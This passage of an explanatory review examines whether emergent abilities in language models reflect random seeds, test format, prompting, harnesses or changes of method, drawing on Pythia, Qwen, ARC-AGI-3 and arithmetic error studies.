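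The experiment used 80 random seeds for each setting. When 90% of the copied statements encouraged the hierarchical rule, the three-layer models' scores formed one cluster at about 70%, which means the models applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored zero. The dip test confirmed that the six-layer models' losses formed more than one cluster.

In this case, the larger models were individually more consistent but varied more from one seed to another. A developer who happened to train one of the six-layer models that scored zero would have seen a drop from about 70%. The clusters also correspond to different rules, so the seed can affect how a model solves a task as well as how often it succeeds.

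The composition of the training data had a similar effect. When the share of statements encouraging the hierarchical rule reached 10%, mean accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80%, but some runs still followed the linear rule. A few did so even when the share was 100%.

### Consequences for both sides of the debate

These findings weaken the argument that better metrics will make jumps disappear, because a continuous measure still separated the runs that had the skill from those that did not. A forecaster could not have predicted from a model's size alone which group it would fall into.

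These results also weaken the claim that an ability becomes available at a particular large scale. If a fifth of the smaller models have the ability, whether it meets the 2022 definition of emergence depends on which seed the developer used. Scale may change the probability of learning the ability, which can rise gradually above a much lower minimum size. The conference summary of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* therefore advises against using a single model to judge what models of its size can do.

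However, random seeds cannot explain every result in the debate. Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same GPT-3 models' arithmetic in two ways. The seeds could have affected how good each model was at arithmetic, but they cannot explain why the curve was abrupt under one score and gradual under the other.

### Evidence from full training runs

The addition, counting and grammar models were tiny, and the Qwen models had already done most of their learning before the new random weights were added, so neither kind of experiment repeats the full training of a large language model.

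The closest evidence comes from the Pythia language models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released nine training runs in addition to the original for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave these models a string followed by a copy of it with the last token missing. They counted a model as having learned to copy if its most probable next token was the missing one.

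Some of the smallest models never learned to do this. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the correct token stayed very small and then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create the jump. But these results are for single prompts. Baherwani and colleagues found that the jump came at different times for different prompts within the same task, so an average over many prompts would rise more smoothly.

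The timing matters because a run that lacks a skill at the end of training might have learned it with more steps, so some of the difference between successful and failed runs may be a difference in when they learn. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports similar variation in timing across six model sizes with three seeds each. Models learned easy tasks before hard ones every time, but when they learned the harder tasks typically differed by 300 to 3,600 training steps between seeds.

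In the same Pythia runs, however, Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy on standard multiple-choice benchmarks was generally consistent across seeds at each model size. They found only two outliers, both 410-million-parameter models with sudden spikes in training loss.

The two findings are compatible, because a benchmark average can stay the same while different runs succeed on different questions. When Van der Wal and colleagues compared the runs' individual answers, agreement between the final models was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their outlier rule, which flags scores more than two standard deviations from the mean, would also miss an even split between runs that learned a skill and runs that didn't. If five of ten runs had learned it, every run would be about one standard deviation from the mean.

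Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities from five Pythia runs at each model size. Early in training, the runs' predictions grew less alike even as every run got better at predicting text. The larger models' predictions later became more similar again, while those of the smallest hardly did. Predictions differed most on rare words, which suggests that seeds matter more for skills that rarely appear in the training data.

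Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights (*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*). The standard deviation of scores between runs was below one percentage point on 12 of 14 tests. On the two smallest tests, it was 1.1 points for HumanEval and 2.2 for COPA, a set of 100 questions about cause and effect. All ten runs used the data in the same order, so these figures exclude any variation caused by changing that order.

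This small spread does not show that success on an emergent skill is equally stable, because the ten models averaged 25.9% on the usual form of MMLU, little better than guessing. Madaan and colleagues did see a sudden jump on MMLU, in both accuracy and a continuous measure, after training a 13-billion-parameter model on about 800 billion tokens. But they trained that model only once, and the ten 7-billion-parameter runs stopped at 210 billion tokens, long before the point where seeds might have made the greatest difference.

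More recent work also shows stable averages but unstable details. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether language models benefit from a short first stage of training on artificial data. Three 3-billion-parameter runs without this stage averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5% on benchmarks, and adding it raised the average by 1.7 to 1.9 points with every seed. But its effect on a grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) found that, starting at 154 million parameters, some identical setups helped in one run and hurt in another.

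### When a second run costs too much

A model's score can vary from one test to the next because its answers are sampled randomly. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each on small sets of math problems and found that scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. Developers can reduce this variation without any new training by averaging repeated tests of the same model, but the average doesn't show how a second training run would have turned out.

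Many researchers accept a single run. *SPICE* (2026), a paper on distributed training, reports one seed per configuration to leave more compute for tuning hyperparameters. To indicate the likely variation, it cites another study in which the loss of 134-million-parameter models had a standard deviation of at most 0.011 across four seeds. A single run is reasonable for comparing losses, but the Qwen experiments show that results on a particular task can still form clusters when the training loss is stable.

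Comparing scores across the last checkpoints of one training run takes little compute and gives an estimate of how much a benchmark score ordinarily fluctuates. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between the last checkpoints of one run also varied more between runs. Variation between checkpoints accounted for 82% of the differences between benchmarks in run-to-run variation in the first set of models and 86% in the second.

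This method cannot reveal a second cluster. In the invented example, the last checkpoints of a successful run might score 89, 90 and 91%. This would suggest an uncertainty of about one percentage point, even though two in five models of that size score 5%.

A limited budget is often better spent on repeating the training of smaller models. Training cost is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so twenty runs with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the data cost about a fifth as much as one full run. If the share of successful runs rises from 5 to 15 to 40% across the smaller sizes, a success at the next size is unsurprising. If none of the smaller runs succeeds, the developer can still put an upper bound on the success rate at those sizes, although the models may be too small to learn the task with any seed.

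Single runs at many sizes also provide some protection against mistaking a lucky seed for an effect of size. Suppose the three smallest models fail and the three largest succeed. If size made no difference, the chance of that exact pattern would be at most 1 in 64. The pattern is good evidence that size matters, but not that the ability first becomes possible at the fourth size.

One successful training run is enough to show that a model of that size can learn the skill, but a failed run doesn't rule it out. This matters little when a developer safety-tests a finished model, because that is the model people will use. But if the developer trains the model again with a new seed, the first version's failure on a test of a dangerous skill doesn't show that the second version lacks the skill.

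## New ability or better access: answer format, prompting and training on the test task

A model can have a skill and still fail a test of it. It may answer in the wrong format, misread the instructions, ignore the worked examples in the prompt, or lose track of its earlier work. Elicitation is the prompting, examples, tools or fine-tuning that testers use to get a model to show an ability. If a larger model needs less elicitation than smaller ones, it can score much higher even when it is hardly more skilled.

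In the invented example below, a model's score is the share of questions it gives a usable answer to, multiplied by the share of those answers that are right.

| Parameters | Usable answers | Usable answers that are right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| 4 billion | 4% | 55% | 2% |
| 16 billion | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| 64 billion | 96% | 65% | 62% |

The score rises about sixtyfold while the skill improves by 15 points. To separate the two, a tester has to make the test easier to take without making the questions easier. This is hard in practice because help with taking a test often includes some help with the subject.

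### Comparing answer probabilities with written answers

A model that writes a wrong answer may still give the right answer a higher probability than the listed alternatives. Hu and Frank (2024) approached this problem through developmental psychology in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. Children sometimes fail a task because of "task demands", meaning difficulties unrelated to the ability the psychologist wants to measure. For example, infants of six to nine months look toward objects an adult names, long before they can say the words.

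Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on an easier and a harder version of each task. For number-pattern puzzles and trick questions, the harder version required a written answer, and the easier one compared the probabilities of listed answers. For word prediction and grammar, the harder version asked the model a question, such as which of two sentences was more grammatical. The easier version directly measured the probability the model gave to the word or the sentences.

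Models generally did better on the easier versions, and the gap between versions was smaller for larger models. This trend was statistically significant in every area except the trick questions, although the gap hardly changed with size in the Pythia family. Hu and Frank also tested ten checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model on the puzzles and word prediction. The easier versions revealed both abilities earlier in training.

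A model is more likely to be right by chance when it picks from listed answers than when it writes its own, so a gap between the two versions isn't always evidence of a hidden skill. On the trick questions, for example, the tester compared the correct answer only with the intuitive wrong one, and the small models slightly preferred the correct answer. But they gave much more probability to other, unusual answers, so they probably hadn't worked out the solution.

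The grammar test is better evidence because both versions offered two choices, so guessing would score 50% on either. The Pythia and OLMo models did little better than chance when asked which sentence was grammatical, but they generally gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. A tester who only asked the question would have concluded that these models lacked the skill.

### Lettered options in MMLU

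The usual form of MMLU lists four options and asks for a letter. In the cloze form, the tester shows only the question and takes the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) found that accuracy rises more smoothly with training computation in the cloze form. The paper suggests that the usual form measures both knowledge and skill at answering multiple-choice questions. Small models, for instance, have a strong bias toward option A.

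This may help explain why Du and colleagues found a flat stretch on MMLU that remained under continuous metrics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues likewise found that the Brier score on MMLU still improved sharply between 10²² and 10²³ FLOPs. A continuous metric can correct for all-or-nothing scoring, but not for a model's inability to use lettered options. The departure from trend on MMLU may therefore partly reflect a change in how well models handle the format, as the two clusters in the Qwen2.5 experiment also suggest.

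### Examples and instructions in the prompt

Testers often put a few solved examples in the prompt before the question, which is called few-shot prompting. In-context learning is a model's ability to infer the task from such examples without any change to its parameters. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, Lu and colleagues argued in 2023 that in-context learning can explain most emergent abilities.

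If they are right, larger models have improved at one general skill that affects many tests. Ten benchmarks that jumped at about the same scale would then be evidence of one change rather than ten. Removing the examples should also make most of the jumps shrink or disappear.

To find out whether a jump depends on solved examples, a tester can run the prompt check from Zhao's monograph with and without them at every model size. If only the large model succeeds with examples and every model fails without them, the jump depends on the examples. They may have shown the model how to solve the problem, or only what an answer should look like. To tell these apart, the tester can replace the answers in the examples with random ones in the same format. If the score hardly changes, that suggests the model needed only the format.

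On some tests, such as the odd-rule tasks in the PassUntil experiments, using the examples is the skill itself.

Trying many prompts can also inflate a score. If a model guesses on 100 four-option questions, and its answers under 20 prompts are independent, its best score will average about 33%, eight points above chance. The tester should therefore choose the prompt using one set of questions, report the score on another, and try the same number of prompts on every model. Hu and Frank used only one wording for each question about text, but they cite earlier work that found similar results with three wordings in English and Chinese.

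### Fine-tuning smaller models to predict larger ones

Prompting alone may not reveal what a small model could do. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained models further on examples of the task. They tested checkpoints of the OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of grammatical judgment. With few-shot prompts, the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints scored at or near chance, while the two larger models scored above chance by the end of training.

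After fine-tuning, scores began to rise at a higher training loss, which means in weaker models. More fine-tuning data moved this threshold further. Snell and colleagues used the pattern to predict when few-shot scores would start to rise. They represented each curve as a flat line followed by a sloping one, and modeled the loss at which the two meet as

threshold = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are constants that they fitted to the small models' results. They then set D to the number of examples in a few-shot prompt.

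In an invented example with α = 1, scores start to rise at a loss of 2.10 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, 1.95 after 1,000 and 1.80 after 100. Each tenfold reduction in data lowers this threshold loss by 0.15. Extending this pattern to the 5 examples of a few-shot prompt gives a threshold of about 1.60, so the developer can predict the threshold before any model has reached that loss.

The real predictions were within 0.1 of the observed threshold on all four tests. When Snell and colleagues withheld the more advanced 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, they could still predict a threshold that required 4.3 times as much computation on MMLU, 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 times on CoLA and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. The method works on multiple-choice tests where guessing often succeeds, which partly solves a problem that PassUntil leaves open.

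An error of 0.1 in loss can still be a large error in model size. Snell and colleagues also made a prediction for LLaMA 2 on APPS, a set of hard programming problems that even the 70-billion-parameter version almost always failed. They put the threshold only 0.15 below that model's loss, but estimated that reaching it would take about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check this with. They had also compared several formulas on the original four tests, so those results are not a fully independent check of the formula they preferred.

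Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning reveals an ability the model already has or speeds up a change that further training would have produced. Fine-tuning can also teach simple tricks, such as always giving the most common answer in the GSM8K training set, which scores 2.6% on the test. If a small model succeeds after fine-tuning, it is large enough to learn the task from that starting point, but it may not have had the skill beforehand.

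### Giving every model the same training

If only some models have practiced a type of test, comparing their scores can be misleading. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use "training on the test task" to mean practices such as adding instructions or question-and-answer templates to the training text. These practices don't require leaked test questions.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For the same amount of computation, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and on about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. After fine-tuning, the differences between old and new models were small and statistically insignificant.

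Two further experiments support the explanation that newer models had more practice. Fine-tuning only the older models gave them a similar advantage over copies that had not been fine-tuned, and fine-tuning both groups removed it. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, old and new models did about equally well in the cloze form. A gap appeared when the questions had lettered options, then disappeared after all the models trained on multiple-choice questions.

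The same training changed the apparent point of emergence. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise at about 10²² FLOPs, the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. After the models were trained on 64,000 examples, scores began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the scale of the 410-million-parameter version. A straight line against the logarithm of computation explained 63% of the variation in scores before this training and 95% afterwards. Every Pythia model had scored at chance before the training.

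This is good evidence that unfamiliarity with the format delayed the rise on MMLU, because practice questions from other benchmarks are unlikely to contain most of the facts that MMLU tests. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because hundreds of thousands of math problems can teach mathematics as well as the format. The scores may therefore reflect how much each model learned from the practice rather than what it already knew.

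In both studies the threshold moved to weaker models, and even smaller models might still score at chance. The method also needs enough suitable training data, which may be expensive or unavailable. A developer testing for a rare dangerous skill may not have thousands of practice examples.

### Separating pre-training from fine-tuning

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) tries to measure how much of the skill of identifying who did what to whom in a sentence was present before fine-tuning. For example, after reading "The dog took a long walk in the park", the model has to mark the words that answer "Who took a walk?" Griffiths and Musolesi trained four small models on Wikipedia text and used a score called F1 to measure the overlap between the marked words and the correct answer.

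They compared each pre-trained network with an untrained one of the same design. In both, they froze the main layers and trained the output layer and the token embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the network. They also fine-tuned a third version in full. They then repeated the frozen comparison with all the embeddings fixed except the one for the marker between the question and the sentence.

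| | 0.4 million parameters | 3.2 million | 18.9 million | 56.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers, frozen | 24.2 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| Pre-trained layers, frozen | 36.4 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.6 | 53.3 | 63.8 | 65.8 |
| Advantage of pre-training with fixed embeddings | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

Pre-training the layers added 12 to 19 points when the embeddings were trainable. When the embeddings were fixed, it added 3.6 points for the largest model and made no statistically significant difference for the two smallest. Most of the advantage therefore depended on training the embeddings, even though the main layers had not changed.

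The stricter comparison may underestimate what the models knew, because they could adapt to the question format only through one adjustable token. Griffiths and Musolesi say this probably explains the null results in the smallest models. A tester could reasonably treat 3.6 and 18.6 points as low and high estimates of what pre-training contributed in the largest.

All four models had the same task data, but full fine-tuning added another 8 points for the smallest and 21 for the largest. Equal training can help larger models more, so a smooth curve after fine-tuning reflects both existing knowledge and the ability to learn quickly. The models were tiny and none of these scores jumped with size, so the experiment is more useful as a method than as an explanation of published jumps.

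### ARC-AGI-3 under two harnesses

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It controls what information the model receives, which tools it can use and what carries over from one step to the next. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark on which the choice of harness has made a large difference. The ARC Prize Foundation built the benchmark from turn-based games on a grid of colored cells, and the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions.

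For each level that a model completes, the basic score is

(human actions / model actions)²

The human figure comes from the upper-median player among those who completed the level on their first encounter with the game. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels have more weight. In a five-level game, the weights run from 1 to 5 and total 15. A model that completed only the first three levels, using twice as many actions as the human, would earn 0.25 on each and score 0.25 × 6/15, or 10%, overall. Completing all five at that pace would score 25%, and halving the actions would raise that to 100%. The score can quadruple without the model solving any more levels. Caps limit the credit for using fewer actions than the human. Only actions in the game count, so internal computation does not affect the score (*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, 2026).

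The April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* lists 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, as the best score for the March release. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave the same model 0.25% under the first version, which had a different human baseline and a lower cap. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter.

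The Standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. These additions affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than on the Standard harness at maximum effort.

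The Next Web also points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model tested on the Standard harness. That 92-point difference exaggerates the jump between models, which was still large at 55 points on the same harness. The other 37 points come from Astra's change of harness.

OpenAI had already shown that the setup was limiting Sol's performance. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first, using settings that kept its reasoning between actions and condensed older context. OpenAI reported an overall score of 38.3% with these settings. This is directly comparable with 7.8% only if both runs used the same games, because the benchmark's public games are easier than its private ones. The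 single-game result doesn't depend on that comparison, although OpenAI chose which game to show.

A harness can also supply the skill. Researchers at Duke University built one by hand that raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0.0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as evidence that hand-written strategies don't transfer to new games. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, therefore distinguishes harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark from general settings available to every customer. The Decoder reports that he accepts general settings if developers disclose them and the cost.

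ARC Prize also concluded from the Duke result that models' perception of the grids was not the obstacle. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* claims the opposite in its subtitle, that perception rather than planning governs performance. Success on one game shows that perception was good enough there, but the score of zero on the other could be due to poor perception or poor planning.

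OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, calling the model a "meaningful step change". The scores on the Standard harness support this as a description of performance, but they don't isolate the effect of scale, and neither do AISI's comparisons of cyber agents. To find out how much of the skill was new, a tester would have to run the older models with equivalent memory settings and report completed levels separately from the number of actions.

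### When access is the capability

Making an existing skill reliably available can be an important change. A user who writes one short prompt gets little value from a model that gives usable answers 2% of the time. *ARC-AGI-3* accepts that better harnesses have economic value, although ARC Prize doesn't count gains from specialized harnesses as progress toward general intelligence.

Access can also improve after a model's release. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning. Researchers first applied it to existing models through prompts, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. A safety test that uses only today's standard prompt may therefore underestimate what people will later do with the same model.

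Suppose a model scores 5% on a dangerous task with an ordinary prompt and 60% after extensive fine-tuning, and its successor scores 58% and 62% under the same conditions. Performance after fine-tuning has hardly changed, but many more people can now use the skill. Reporting only the fine-tuned scores would miss that increase in risk. If only the ordinary-prompt scores were reported, the first model would seem nearly harmless, even though a well-resourced group could have fine-tuned it to reach 60%.

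## Error patterns: what a model's mistakes say about its method

A model's score reveals little about how it gets its answers. Two models can score 80% on arithmetic even if one recalls memorized answers and the other calculates. Their mistakes are more likely to differ, because recall fails on unfamiliar problems and calculation fails on long or awkward ones. Testers can therefore use wrong answers to look for a change of method without examining the network's internals.

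### Rules on the balance scale

Psychologists developed this approach to study children's reasoning. Robert Siegler's rule assessment method, from 1976, uses a balance scale with weights at various distances from the center. The child predicts whether the scale will tip left, tip right or balance. Some children consider only the number of weights, so they are right whenever the heavier side goes down and wrong whenever the lighter side goes down because its weights are farther out. A child who guesses would get about a third of either kind of problem right, so a score of zero on problems where the lighter side goes down is strong evidence of the weight-only rule.

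A better rule can lower part of the score. Suppose a child starts to consider distance as well as weight, but doesn't know how to combine them and guesses when they conflict. Her score falls from 100% to about 33% on conflict items where the heavier side goes down. It rises from zero to about 33% on those where the lighter side goes down, so her total score may hardly change.

Jansen and van der Maas (2002), in *The Development of Children's Rule Use on the Balance Scale Task*, describe development as a sequence of increasingly complex rules. But the results depend on which rules the psychologist thinks of. *The Balance-Scale Dilemma* added further rules to Siegler's list, including one in which the student adds weight and distance, and found that students whom Siegler's method grouped together were using different rules. The results also depend on test conditions. Hofman, Visser and colleagues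 (2015), in *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited*, found more evidence of distinct rules among 779 people who took a paper test than among 808 who took an online version with feedback and time pressure.

Researchers who study animals have a similar problem, since several mental processes can produce the same behavior. In *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, Taylor, Bastos and colleagues contrast "success testing", which checks whether an animal or machine can solve a problem, with "signature testing", which looks for characteristic errors and biases. They recommend signature testing for comparing different kinds of minds.

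### Working out the wrong answers in advance

For a language model, the procedure has five steps:

1. List the methods the model might use. For arithmetic, these include recall of memorized answers, surface heuristics (rules of thumb that use only some features of the problem), and an algorithm such as long multiplication.
2. Work out which wrong answers each method would produce, and on which problems.
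3. Sort the model's actual errors into these classes.
4. Calculate how many errors would fall into each class if the model were guessing or using a rival method. This is the null baseline.
5. Repeat the analysis at every model size, and check whether the mix of errors changes where the score jumped.

The table below applies the second step to 34 × 29 = 986.

| Method | Likely wrong answers | Problems that should cause trouble |
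|---|---|---|
| Recall | 952 (34 × 28) or 957 (33 × 29) | Those that are rare in the training text |
| Heuristics for the last digit and approximate size | 956, 966 or 1006 | Those with many plausible answers |
| Long multiplication with a forgotten carry | 956 | Those with carries |

A person gets 956 by multiplying 4 by 9, writing the 6 of 36 and forgetting to carry the 3. The heuristics can also produce 956, so a single error seldom shows which method was used. The best test items are ones where the methods give different answers, like the sentences that distinguished the two grammar rules in the experiments on random seeds.

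### Addition errors near a carry

Research on addition shows how specific the predictions can be. According to *AI-rithmetic* (2026), misalignment and close-carry errors together account for 87.9% of addition errors in Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% in GPT-5 and 92.4% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Misalignment means the model shifts one number sideways. In a close-carry error, the model carries when two digits add up to 9 or fails to carry when they add up to 10. If carry errors were equally likely in every column, only about 19% would occur in columns with those sums, because 19 of the 100 possible digit pairs add up to 9 or 10.

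*AI-rithmetic* also finds that close-carry errors are largely consistent with independent slips. A model that gets 2% of close carries wrong would, using the same method, make no such errors on 98% of problems with one close carry and 82% of problems with ten.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) offers a possible reason for errors near the boundary. In its noisy quantization model, the network estimates a continuous quantity and rounds it down to get the carry. For 46 + 53, the units add up to 9, so the quantity is 0.9 and the carry should be 0. If the estimate has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, it exceeds 1 about 16% of the time, and the network wrongly carries. For 46 + 59, the quantity is 1.5 and the noise almost never matters. Because a wrong carry changes the next digit to the left by one, the model predicts off-by-one errors mostly in columns just to the left of those whose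 sums are close to a multiple of ten. A network that confused neighboring digits would also make off-by-one errors, but they would be no more common in those columns than in others.

### Multiplication in seven sizes of Qwen2.5

Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, looked for a change of method across seven Qwen2.5 models, which had to give only the final answer to every problem from 1 × 1 to 99 × 99. Sato also measured each model's zero-error horizon, the largest n for which it solves every multiplication problem with numbers up to n. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has a horizon of 126 because it answers 127 × 82 with 10,314 instead of 10,414.

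Sato calls an error structured if the model's answer is off by a multiple of 10, up to 100. The 32-billion-parameter model answered 34 × 29 with 1006, which is 20 too high, so this error is structured. The last digit is right, and Sato considers such near misses typical of a carrying mistake in long multiplication.

In the table, corpus correlation is the rank correlation between how often a problem appears in C4, a large collection of web text, and whether the model solves it. The last column, calculated from Sato's figures, is this correlation divided by the highest value possible at the model's accuracy.

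| Parameters | Accuracy | Horizon | Errors | Structured | Corpus correlation | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 55.0% | 0 | 4,412 | 58% | 0.27 | 31% |
| 1.5 billion | 75.9% | 20 | 2,360 | 78% | 0.20 | 27% |
| 3 billion | 79.3% | 15 | 2,032 | 76% | 0.19 | 27% |
| 7 billion | 93.2% | 22 | 668 | 84% | 0.11 | 26% |
| 14 billion | 97.1% | 26 | 287 | 87% | 0.07 | 23% |
| 32 billion | 98.6% | 33 | 140 | 86% | 0.04 | 17% |
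| 72 billion | 98.6% | 42 | 141 | 90% | 0.04 | 18% |

Sato interprets these trends as a shift from memorization to algorithmic reasoning. Most of the fall in the corpus correlation, which looks like the most direct evidence for this shift, is a side effect of higher accuracy. If a model gets a fraction p of the problems right and no two problems are equally common, the correlation cannot exceed √(3p(1 − p)). This limit is 0.86 for the smallest model and 0.21 for the largest. The raw correlation falls by a factor of seven, but as a share of the limit it falls by less than half. Common problems also tend to involve small numbers, which are easier by any method.

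The structured share needs a baseline, which Sato does not give. If a model recalled the answer to a neighboring problem, such as 34 × 28, its error would equal one of the two factors. Only 9 of the numbers from 1 to 99 are multiples of 10, so about 9% of such errors would count as structured. Even the smallest model, at 58%, is far above that. But a model that always got the last digit right and came within 100 of the correct answer would score 100% without doing any long multiplication. The measure is therefore good evidence that models of every size are not simply confusing neighboring facts, but it does not show whether they use heuristics or an algorithm.

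Not every slip in long multiplication would count, either. In 29 × 34, forgetting the 2 carried from 9 × 3 gives 786, which is 200 less than the correct answer, 986. The answer 1006 doesn't come from a forgotten carry, since the person would have to carry 5 instead of 3 from 9 × 4.

The effect of carries supports the same conclusion as Sato's other results, but it depends on whether success is measured in odds or percentage points. Sato fitted a logistic regression, which models the odds of a correct answer, and defined a problem as having a carry if any digit of one number times any digit of the other is at least 10. The coefficients imply that a tenfold increase in model size multiplies the odds of success by about 6 on problems without a carry and by 4.2 on problems with one. Sato takes the smaller improvement on carry problems as a sign that larger models calculate. Suppose a small model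 gets 60% of the problems without a carry and 50% of those with one. The same coefficients predict 90% and 81% for a model ten times as large, so the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 9 even though it widens in terms of odds.

The horizon's growth shows at least that errors are not scattered at random. The largest model is 98.6% accurate overall, so if its errors were spread evenly, it would miss about 25 of the 1,764 problems up to 42 × 42, but it misses none. However, memorization could also produce this pattern, because problems with small numbers are more common in text. The horizon also varies with the wording of the prompt. For the 14-billion-parameter model, it ranged from 26 to 43 across five prompts.

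None of these measures identifies a size at which the method changed. The structured share and accuracy both rise most between the two smallest models. After that, the structured share rises slowly, and the difference between the two largest models (86% and 90%) could easily be due to chance.

### Odd and even digits

Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested five small models on 16,991 multiplication problems and compared their errors with an explicit baseline. Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, got 3,542 tens digits wrong. In 92.7% of these cases, the wrong digit had the same parity as the right one (both odd or both even). Random wrong digits would match in parity 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits share the right digit's parity.

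A model may also write some digits more often than others, so Bolton and colleagues calculated a second baseline from how often the model wrote each digit in each column. For the tens column, it was almost the same as the first. For the units column, it was 79.1%, because three quarters of all the products are even and the model mostly wrote even digits. The observed figure for the units column was 89.8%, which is 45 points above random guessing and 11 points above the second baseline.

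The tens column is evidence against ordinary carrying mistakes. A carry that is off by one always changes the digit's parity. A forgotten carry preserves parity only if the carry was even, which is true for 26 of the 58 pairs of nonzero digits whose product is 10 or more. So a model that multiplied correctly but forgot the carry from the units would preserve parity about 45% of the time, no better than guessing.

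A simple heuristic would fit better. The last digit of a product and the parity of its tens digit depend only on the last digits of the numbers being multiplied and the parities of their tens digits. A model could learn this relation from 400 pairs without being able to compute the exact tens digit. Bolton and colleagues similarly suggest that the network tracks parity more reliably than the digit itself. This would be consistent with *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), which found number representations that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, although Bolton and colleagues did not look inside their models.

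In the two highest columns, the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands, 64% and 85% of the errors were off by one, compared with about 20% for randomly chosen wrong digits. Faulty carries could cause this, but so could a slightly wrong estimate of the whole product. If the right answer is 301,000 and the estimate is 299,000, the first digit is off by one. Qwen3.5-2B's answers were off by only 1.1% on average. The noisy quantization model, which works well for addition, fitted Qwen3.5-2B's errors on two-digit multiplication worse than a flat line did.

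A model's accuracy is a poor guide to its method. The 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 was more accurate than the 2-billion one (60.8% against 56.4%) but preserved parity in only 69.5% of its tens-column errors. Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B preserved parity at close to the baseline rate. Bolton and colleagues suggest that these two may have been guessing, since they solved fewer than 30% of the problems. That explanation is incomplete, because Qwen3.5-2B solved only 26.5% of the problems with two three-digit numbers and still preserved parity in 91% of its hundreds-column errors. With only one training run of each model, we can't tell whether the difference between the two Qwen3.5 models is due to size or to the random seed.

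### Do two models fail on the same items?

Sorting errors requires a theory of what each method would get wrong. A tester without one can still check whether two models fail on the same items. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure this with a statistic they call error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

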